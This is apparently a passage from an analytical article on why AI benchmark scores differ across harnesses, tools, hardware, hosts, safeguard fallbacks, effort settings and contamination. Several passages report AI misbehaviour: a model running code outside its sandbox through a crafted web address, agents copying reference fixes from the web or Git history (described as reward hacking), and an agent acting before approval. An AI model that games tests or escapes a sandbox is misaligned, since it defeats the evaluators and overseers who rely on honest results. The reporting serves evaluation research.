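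This settles most of the argument about retained reasoning, but not the argument about general-purpose harnesses with extra tools. A company could develop such a harness for ordinary customers, without knowing about the benchmark, and still give its model a code interpreter that another model lacks. ARC Prize's policy is to leave such tools off by default and declare any exceptions.

A standard harness ranks models fairly only if it doesn't discard something that one provider's models rely on, and a low score in it is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Running models in their provider's harness as well shows when the two results disagree. Terminal-Bench's maintainers do this when selecting tasks for their *Harbor-Index*. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attempt each candidate task three times in their own company's harness and three times in Terminus 2, the standard harness.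 A task remains a candidate only if at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeed, so tasks that are hard only because of one harness are less likely to be kept.

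## Tools, computing resources and access to the model

Two evaluators who run the same model in the same harness can still get different scores. One may let the model search the web, or give it a machine with more memory. They may also be testing slightly different systems, because a company that hosts a model can cut its answers short or pass some requests to a weaker model.

### Web search and code execution

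Labs often run Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, both without tools and with tools that let the model search the web, open pages and run code. The scores below come from two reports that accompany new Claude models: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for their 5.1 versions, from September. The last column shows the difference between the two scores.

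| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

If scores with and without tools were listed in the same column, Opus 4.8 with tools (57.9%) would rank above Mythos Preview without them (56.8%), although Mythos Preview scores about seven points higher than Opus 4.8 when both have tools or both lack them. Subtracting a typical gain from the scores with tools wouldn't fix this, because the gain ranges from 4 to 11 points. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 3 points, which is just enough to be statistically significant. With tools, GPT-5.5 led by 0.8 points, a difference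 that could easily be due to chance.

Some leaderboards mix scores achieved with and without tools. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks 74 models in one column, with Mythos Preview first on its with-tools score. The video-conferencing company Zoom started a separate leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, because of this kind of confusion. According to Zoom, other leaderboards also mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions.

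Even scores labelled "with tools" can come from different setups. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens with compaction, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online summary of its test conditions. Mythos 5 had a limit of 1 million tokens and no compaction. This may be why Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview with tools, despite scoring 2.2 points higher without them.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also limited the tool that opens web pages to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. It had found that a model could run its own code outside the sandbox by writing a web address that made an external service execute it. In all three tests, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, since a model with web search may find the answers there.

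LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists with-tools scores in a separate table. In October 2026, the top score was 70.0%, which the Chinese developer Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro in its launch table. That is five points above Fable 5.1, but the entry lists the harness as "Not recorded". Without knowing which tools and token limit Moonshot used, a reader can't tell how much of the lead comes from the model.

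Anthropic's reports don't separate the effect of web search from that of code execution, but tools also help on questions where there should be little to look up. On CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers, tools raised Opus 4.8's score from 80.5% to 89.9% and Mythos 5's from 88.9% to 93.5%. The gap between them shrank from 8.4 points to 3.6, so the two models would look much more alike in a table of with-tools scores.

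### Memory limits and crashes

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its attempts were also failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores differed from the official leaderboard's because its machines enforced memory and processor limits more strictly. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of each for every task. The software that runs a container has one setting for the amount it reserves and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, which left no room for even a brief spike in memory use. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

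To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap at all. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, gives these results for three of the settings:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from 1x |
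|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about +2 points, within chance |
| uncapped | 0.5% | +6 points |

On a benchmark of 89 tasks, 6 points is equivalent to about five more solved tasks.

Raising the limit from 1x to 3x prevented many crashes, lowering the error rate by 3.7 percentage points, but had little effect on the score. The change in success rate could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent had run out of memory while exploring an approach that wasn't leading to a solution. Up to about 3x, extra memory mainly makes the benchmark more reliable without making it easier.

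Beyond 3x, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding test suites.

In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with generous memory limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Tight limits therefore favor models that take the second approach.

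Either limit can make a reasonable test, but they measure different things. Because models differ in what they try first, the choice of limit could also change how they rank. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how often that happens. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, though its size varied, and Anthropic hadn't rigorously tested other labs' models.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and varied the memory. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. Anthropic had expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. It doesn't report whether the difference was statistically significant.

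Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the computing resources reserved for each task and the limit at which the task is killed. The kill limit should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that the extra resources don't raise scores by more than chance would. A 3x kill limit met both conditions on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Anthropic used it to test Fable 5 on version 2.1. Until evaluators publish and match these settings, Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points.

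### Time limits

A time limit makes the score depend on speed as well. If the machine or the model's replies are slow, the agent completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, but it hasn't measured the effect. A lab can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators can't easily do the same.

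The harness can waste time too. At the "xhigh" effort setting, Terminus 2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent because of how it waits for commands to finish, so Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some evaluators remove the time limit. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form, normally within six hours. Anthropic dropped that limit for Fable 5.1, so the model's score of 87.6% isn't directly comparable with scores from runs limited to six hours.

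Scores from different machines can be close when the harness and effort setting are the same. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the leaderboard's maintainers ran it in mini-SWE-agent and 83% when Anthropic did, a difference that could be due to chance.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has longer time limits and gives a few tasks more memory and processing power, which should reduce these effects further. Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. Both differences are within the noise, which is encouraging, but two comparisons with standard errors of about two points can't rule out that the machines have a small effect on scores.

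### Hosting companies and interfaces

Outside evaluators usually use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a company's servers. If a model's weights are public, many companies can host it, and they don't all run it equally well. Epoch AI got empty and cut-off answers from some hosts on GPQA-Diamond, and the scores of all five open models it tested varied with the host.

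Many of the lost points came from how hosts served the models. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and others allowed shorter replies than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI had to exclude several hosts with lower limits.

These differences are larger than those in Epoch AI's published scores. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. For its published scores, it normally reruns the test until no errors remain. Evaluators who don't check for such errors could publish lower scores for a model because of its host's faults.

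Hosts served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably less well than they served the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that other releases have also come with bugs that hosts fixed over time. The faults it found are probably out of date, but the pattern matters for every release, because demand for independent scores is highest when a model is new, which is also when its hosting is least reliable.

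The interface can also change the score. Most companies accept requests in a format called Chat Completions, which lets an evaluator test many models with the same code. But this format may lack features of a company's own interface. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface, and the Chinese lab MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions. These company-reported figures suggest that a common interface, like a standard harness, can lower some models' scores more than others'.

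The developer's own service is the natural reference for how a model should perform, but Epoch AI points out that it often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts, which is a problem for anyone with secret test questions. It may also have limits that don't apply inside the lab. For example, nobody can reproduce Mythos 5's no-tools score on Humanity's Last Exam through Anthropic's public API, because some questions take longer than the hour the API allows for a reply.

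### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got different scores

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have identical weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. The difference comes from the safeguards around Fable 5, the version for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic initially offered it only to a few vetted partners.

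Programs called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of frontier AI models. If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Through the API, flagged requests are refused by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer them.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they triggered in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the other attempts, Fable 5's success rate on the affected ones was about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark was only 5.3 points. Opus 4.8 may be especially weak on those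 tasks, or it may do worse when it takes over another model's unfinished work. Some of the difference could also be chance.

The safeguards also changed comparisons with other labs. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Mythos 5 scored 4.6 points higher, but Fable 5, the version most customers could use, scored less than one point higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the safeguards made almost no difference. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

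Anthropic's June table gives scores for both versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on only some benchmarks. For Humanity's Last Exam, it lists only Mythos 5. R&D World reproduced part of the table and marked Fable 5's missing scores with an asterisk, explaining that they effectively matched Mythos 5's unless a classifier intervened. Classifiers did intervene on this exam, where Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions. If those questions were of typical difficulty and Opus 4.8 answered them, the score without tools would fall by about 0.8 points.

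In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz asked for both scores on every benchmark and the share of tasks that triggered the safeguards. That share is useful even when the two scores are close, because it shows how much of the work the named model did.

### How outside testers handled the refusals

Independent evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score the requests that Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes several solutions.

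When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, whose answers counted toward Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis names the fallback in the model's label, listing "Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)" at 55.5% on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that used Opus 4.8's answers where Fable 5 refused and one that counted refusals as failures. The two methods gave similar results on its overall index (75.14% and 74.92%). On GPQA-Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th. The lower score mostly reflects refusals, so it isn't evidence that Fable 5 is bad at science. Opus 4.8 must have supplied more than a third of the correct answers behind the higher score.

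Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, tried to separate Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 only as a separate event in the log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. With the other tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 24.0%.

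Counting Opus 4.8's answers measures what people get in Anthropic's apps, while counting refusals as failures measures the API's default behavior. Leaving out the affected tasks comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, as long as the evaluator leaves them out for every model, but the result gives little information about the subjects that the classifiers block.

Anthropic also insisted on keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days to detect misuse. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data, to log all human access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Benchmark maintainers would still have had to leave their secret questions with the company whose model they were testing. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on these terms.

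The system called Fable 5 could also change after a test. Anthropic withdrew the model, later restored access, and then adjusted the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. When the model returned in July, some users thought it had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester reran its benchmark and found that the weights hadn't changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A score for Fable 5 therefore needs a date as well as a rule for handling refusals.

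### Whether later models have the same problem

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, also have the same weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. The new model therefore led Opus 5 by 3.5 points with the safeguards and 8.6 without them. paddo points out that the benchmark's subjects include physics simulation and formal proofs but not cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity classifiers seem to have blocked harmless work.

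The 55.8% may understate the performance of the version customers received. In a footnote on its launch page, Anthropic attributes the gap to "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards". It says the released safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. The same launch used a different scoring rule for OSWorld and AutomationBench, a benchmark of office work, giving Fable 5.1 zero on any task where the safeguards intervened.

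In some security tests, the fallback model handled nearly all the requests. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a coding agent against simulated attacks from the security company Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests. Opus 5 also passed 57% of its requests in that test to another model.

Anthropic has since offered an alternative to its data-retention rule. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that new safeguards for enterprise customers can protect data as well as not keeping it would. TechSpot reported in September that Anthropic planned to start offering them in the fall. ARC Prize now lists an ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.2, so the data terms no longer seem to prevent ARC Prize from testing Anthropic's models. A small evaluator without an enterprise contract may still face the original rule.

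The two-version arrangement continues with the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) confirms that the models differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic now accepts applications for Mythos 5.2 from organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. An evaluator who only wants to run general benchmarks may not qualify, and would then have to test Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on.

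## Reasoning effort, budgets and number of attempts

Even with the same model, harness and machine, a score depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks, each a simulated workday in which most of the difficulty comes from dealing with colleagues, such as knowing whose approval a decision needs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20.2% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 47.0% at maximum effort.

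### Three ways to use more computation

A model can reason for longer before each reply, take more steps, or make several attempts and use a rule to select one. Raising the effort setting often increases both the reasoning and the number of steps. On CoworkerBench, raising Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort increased its reasoning tokens per run from 751 to 42,737 and its turns from 16 to 47. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also reasoned much more at its higher setting but took about the same number of turns (37, compared with 36 at the lower setting).

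Evaluators can also let several agents work on a task, or let one agent continue for several sessions. In Anthropic's tests on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team of agents. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team, slightly above Mythos 5 alone. On ProgramBench, the budget was one to five "episodes" of up to a million tokens each. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%. The weaker model with the largest budget again beat the stronger one with the smallest.

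### Why "high" means different things

Companies use different scales for reasoning effort. According to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), OpenAI's settings run from none to max, Google offers a "thinking level", and DeepSeek uses a number. Raising that number from 25 to 100 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but took about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

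The settings also work in different ways, and "high" does not correspond to the same amount of computation across models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3 has its reasoning interrupted when it reaches a budget, and Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget.

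The average number of reasoning tokens per run on CoworkerBench shows how far apart the labels can be:

| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 6 (low) | 9,637 (max) |
| Grok 4.7 | 3,909 (low) | 25,528 (xhigh) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11,101 (low) | 41,299 (high) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,571 (low) | 71,745 (max) |

Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning tokens at "low" effort than GPT-6.2 Astra did at "max". Naming the effort settings on a leaderboard is better than omitting them, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, for example, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash (High) at 49.6% and Claude Fable 5 (Max) at 45.0% on the APEX-Agents benchmark, but readers can't tell from these labels which model did more computation.

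Models run at different effort levels when the setting is left blank. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that GPT-5.6 models then run at medium effort, while the documented default for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is high. Turning reasoning off can make a run more expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it made 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Because each call re-sends the record of the run, the tasks cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort.

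### One success, or success every time

To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. Now imagine picking k of those n runs at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The rest contain at least one success, so

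pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model solves a task in 3 of 10 runs, its pass@1 on that task is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 35 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or about 83%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

The formula above gives an unbiased estimate, provided that n is at least k. Treating the observed 30% as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁴ gives 76%, but because the observed rate is uncertain, this shortcut produces estimates that are too low on average.

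Some uses require an agent to succeed every time. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is estimated similarly, as C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the same example, only 3 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 7%. The same ten runs can therefore give a score of 7%, 30% or 83%, depending on the metric.

On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had a pass@1 of 68.2%. It solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times. Barres and colleagues emphasize the last figure because an agent at work can't take back an email it has already sent. In a task that involved rescheduling a television program, Astra did everything right in one run, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

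The choice of measure can also change the ranking:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |

Opus 5.5's 2-point lead in the middle column could easily be due to chance. The 16-point gap in the last column is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is better evidence that Gemini was more consistent.

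Readers can't work out pass@k from a published pass@1, because tasks differ in difficulty. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had a 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four independent attempts, so it must have failed some tasks almost every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it could solve nearly all the tasks it sometimes failed.

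#### Choosing among the attempts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the grader, but a user still needs a way to find that attempt. In the paper that introduced HumanEval, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of the exercises in one attempt and 77.5% in at least one of 100 attempts. Selecting the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability gave a score of 44.5%, so most of the apparent gain from 100 attempts depended on knowing which answers were right.

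Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a correctness check fails. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort setting. But the strategy allows a second attempt when the benchmark's own grader rejects the first, while the fixed setting allows only one. The saving is useful where a reliable check exists. To find out whether starting at low effort improves success, the researchers would also have to allow a second attempt at the fixed setting.

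### Average runs and best runs

Averaging several runs makes a score more stable, while reporting the best run raises it. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 0.9 points and is as likely to be too high as too low. The best of the five is typically about 2.3 points above the model's true average.

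Evaluators differ in how many runs they average. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and the 100 tasks of GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, five times. It runs the 91 tasks of its own AA-Briefcase only once. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, ranks models both by the average of five attempts and by the best of five, which is clear as long as readers don't confuse the two rankings.

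Choosing the best effort level after seeing the results can also inflate a score. According to a note to the launch table for GPT-6 Astra, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Anthropic usually ran Mythos 5 at maximum effort and averaged five trials, though it used high effort on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the example above, if effort made no difference and a lab ran each of six levels once, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high. Averaging five runs at each level before choosing would reduce the error to about 1.1 points.

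Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, follow the second procedure. They average five runs at each effort level and report each model's score at its best level. On Diamond, the hardest 50 of the benchmark's 150 programming tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, compared with 5.7% in Anthropic's table, which uses the xhigh setting for every model. The different rules may explain this small gap.

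Reporting a model's score at its best effort level is reasonable when users can choose that level too. But the best level isn't always the highest, so users may not know in advance which to pick. Fable 5 did best at high effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, and Anthropic had to correct its report, which originally named maximum effort.

### Does more effort raise the score?

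Fable 5's score on FrontierCode Diamond rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum, according to Digital Applied (2026), which based its figures on Anthropic's system card. The card shows these two results only in a chart, but its text gives a 30.2% pass rate at xhigh. The chart also plots pass rates, so going from xhigh to maximum added about 0.7 points, or a third of a task, and nearly all of the improvement came at lower effort levels. GPT-5.5 stayed at around 5% to 6% at every level.

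In an influential earlier study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, completing 21,730 runs for about $40,000. Their abstract reports that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The detailed result is weaker, with accuracy lower or unchanged in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Those comparisons covered only four models: three Claude models with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. Even if there were no ties and reasoning made no difference, it would appear to hurt in at least 21 of 36 comparisons about one time in five by chance. "High" for the Claude models meant just 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software that connected them to the benchmarks. The study is good evidence that reasoning didn't reliably help those models in those harnesses, but not that it made them worse.

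The leaderboard has kept growing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes 29,923 of its runs, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. But many combinations of model and harness are missing, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single setting.

Newer experiments mostly favor higher effort. Barres and colleagues tested nine models at two effort levels, and all nine scored higher at the upper one. Only the gains of Opus 5.5 (26.3 points) and GPT-6.2 Astra (13.5) were statistically significant on their own, but if effort made no difference, all nine would improve only about once in 500 times. At higher effort, the models omitted required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often.

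*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, also found that GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in reasoning effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored less than 2 points lower at high effort than at medium, differences within the margin of error. Longer reasoning may have hurt Qwen by filling its limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. All 65 runs that ran out of context were Qwen's.

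Sun and colleagues likewise found that totals usually rose with effort, but that models failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to xhigh made it fail eight tasks it had previously solved and solve five it had previously failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Each task was run only once per level, and a split of eight to five could easily be due to chance. In a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as would be expected by chance, so they don't show that extra reasoning made particular tasks harder.

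Better problem-solving may not account for all of the gain from higher reasoning effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the reference fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Scores that rise with effort on that version of the benchmark therefore partly measure how persistently the agent searches for an existing answer.

On other tasks, more reasoning has no steady effect. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tested models on choosing stocks and found that more effort changed how they ranked companies but didn't consistently improve returns after costs. The pattern Kapoor and colleagues reported doesn't seem to persist for the current leading models on most agentic benchmarks, but the benefit of more effort still depends on the model and the task, and on ARC-AGI-3 it also depended heavily on the harness.

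### A ranking that depends on the budget

Results for two models on CoworkerBench show why "the same budget" is ambiguous. Barres and colleagues tested Hy4, a cheap model, only at high effort, and Opus 5.5 at low and maximum effort. For each limit, the table below gives the best result whose average use stays within that limit.

| Limit per run | Opus 5.5 | Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20.2% (low, $0.33) | 32.3% ($0.16) |
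| 45,000 reasoning tokens | 47.0% (max, 42,737) | 32.3% (35,995) |
| 25 minutes of simulated time | 47.0% (max, 23.5 minutes) | 32.3% (22 minutes) |

Hy4 scores 12 points higher than Opus 5.5 when both spend the same amount of money, but 15 points lower when both use the same number of tokens or the same amount of time. Both gaps are more than two standard errors. Hy4 uses almost as many tokens as Opus 5.5 does at maximum effort, but its tokens cost far less.

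The $0.50 would also cover three attempts with Hy4, which solved 52.0% of tasks at least once in three runs. That helps only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Opus 5.5 also has intermediate settings that might do better than low effort within the budget. Because the table uses average costs, a strict limit would cut off some runs and lower the scores.

The last row uses CoworkerBench's simulated clock, which advances 30 seconds every turn however long the model thinks, so it doesn't measure real waiting time. The fixed step makes deadlines independent of server speed, but it also favors models that do a lot of reasoning in each turn.

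### The case for score-cost curves

A score-cost curve plots a model's score at each effort level against the money, tokens or time it used. Readers can then compare models at their own budget, using measured amounts instead of labels such as "high". The curve also shows whether the score is still rising at the highest setting.

Reporting cost alongside scores can reveal large differences that a table of best scores hides. On CoworkerBench, Fable 5.2 scored 57.3% at $7.54 per run and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.3% at $1.38. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort scored 55.1% for $0.43, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 50.0% for $7.33. Only 6 of the 20 combinations of model and effort were on the cost frontier, meaning that no cheaper combination scored as high.

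Labs already publish some of these results. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 plots SWE-Bench Pro scores against the average cost per task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in roughly 40 simulated minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.7% in roughly 75.

A curve in dollars can be out of date within months because prices change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to about half their price within two quarters. Evaluators can date their prices and publish the numbers of input, cached and output tokens separately, so that readers can recalculate the cost.

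Using list prices instead of measured costs would be worse. Moon cites research by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more to run in about a third of 336 comparisons, largely because models use very different numbers of tokens.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure because companies divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Many companies also bill for reasoning that customers can't see, so outsiders have to trust the reported count. *The Price of Thought* warns against treating these counts as identical units. Dollars are the better measure for a customer because the bill includes the hidden tokens, though prices also reflect each company's profit margin.

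Waiting time matters to users but is hard to measure fairly. Kapoor and colleagues ran so many tests in parallel that rate limits distorted their timings. Sun and colleagues estimated waiting time from the number of tokens and valued it at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. In their example with GPT-5.6 Terra, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost. This assumes the user does nothing else while waiting, which is unlikely when an agent works in the background for hours.

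Curves are also expensive to produce. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. At that rate, five runs at each of five effort levels would cost around $20,000. Testers may also lack time. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level because the testing window was short. Where a full curve is impractical, reporting results at two or three effort levels, with the measured cost of each, would still let readers make a rough comparison.

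## Contamination and how labs screen for it

An agent with a larger budget may spend part of it looking for a published answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on SWE-Bench Pro. This is a form of contamination, which is any exposure of a model to a benchmark's tasks or answers. With static benchmarks, contamination mostly happens in training. An agent can also find the answer during the test, on the web or in files the evaluator left on the agent's machine. Each route needs its own countermeasure, because an agent can still search GitHub if its training data was filtered, and a model without network access still has whatever it memorized in training.

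### Three routes to the answer

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects whose code many labs train on. OpenAI first noticed the consequences when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1. The model had apparently learned about the later version in training.

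Models can find benchmark answers on the web during a test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models, had an AI auditor read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, Opus 4.8 found the accepted fix or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. Another agent found a copy of SWE-bench that displayed the hidden tests and the accepted fix.

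Answers can also be in the test environment itself, usually in the Git history. Git, the software programmers use to track changes, stores every version of a project. If the history includes versions from after the fix, an agent can display the fix with a single command.

Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that the SWE-Bench Pro score of Laguna M.1, a model from the AI company Poolside, rose by 20% over one weekend during training. It reached about 64%, enough to lead the public leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had been taking fixes from the repositories' commit history. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agentic benchmarks Poolside used had similar leaks, through either the commit history or the web.

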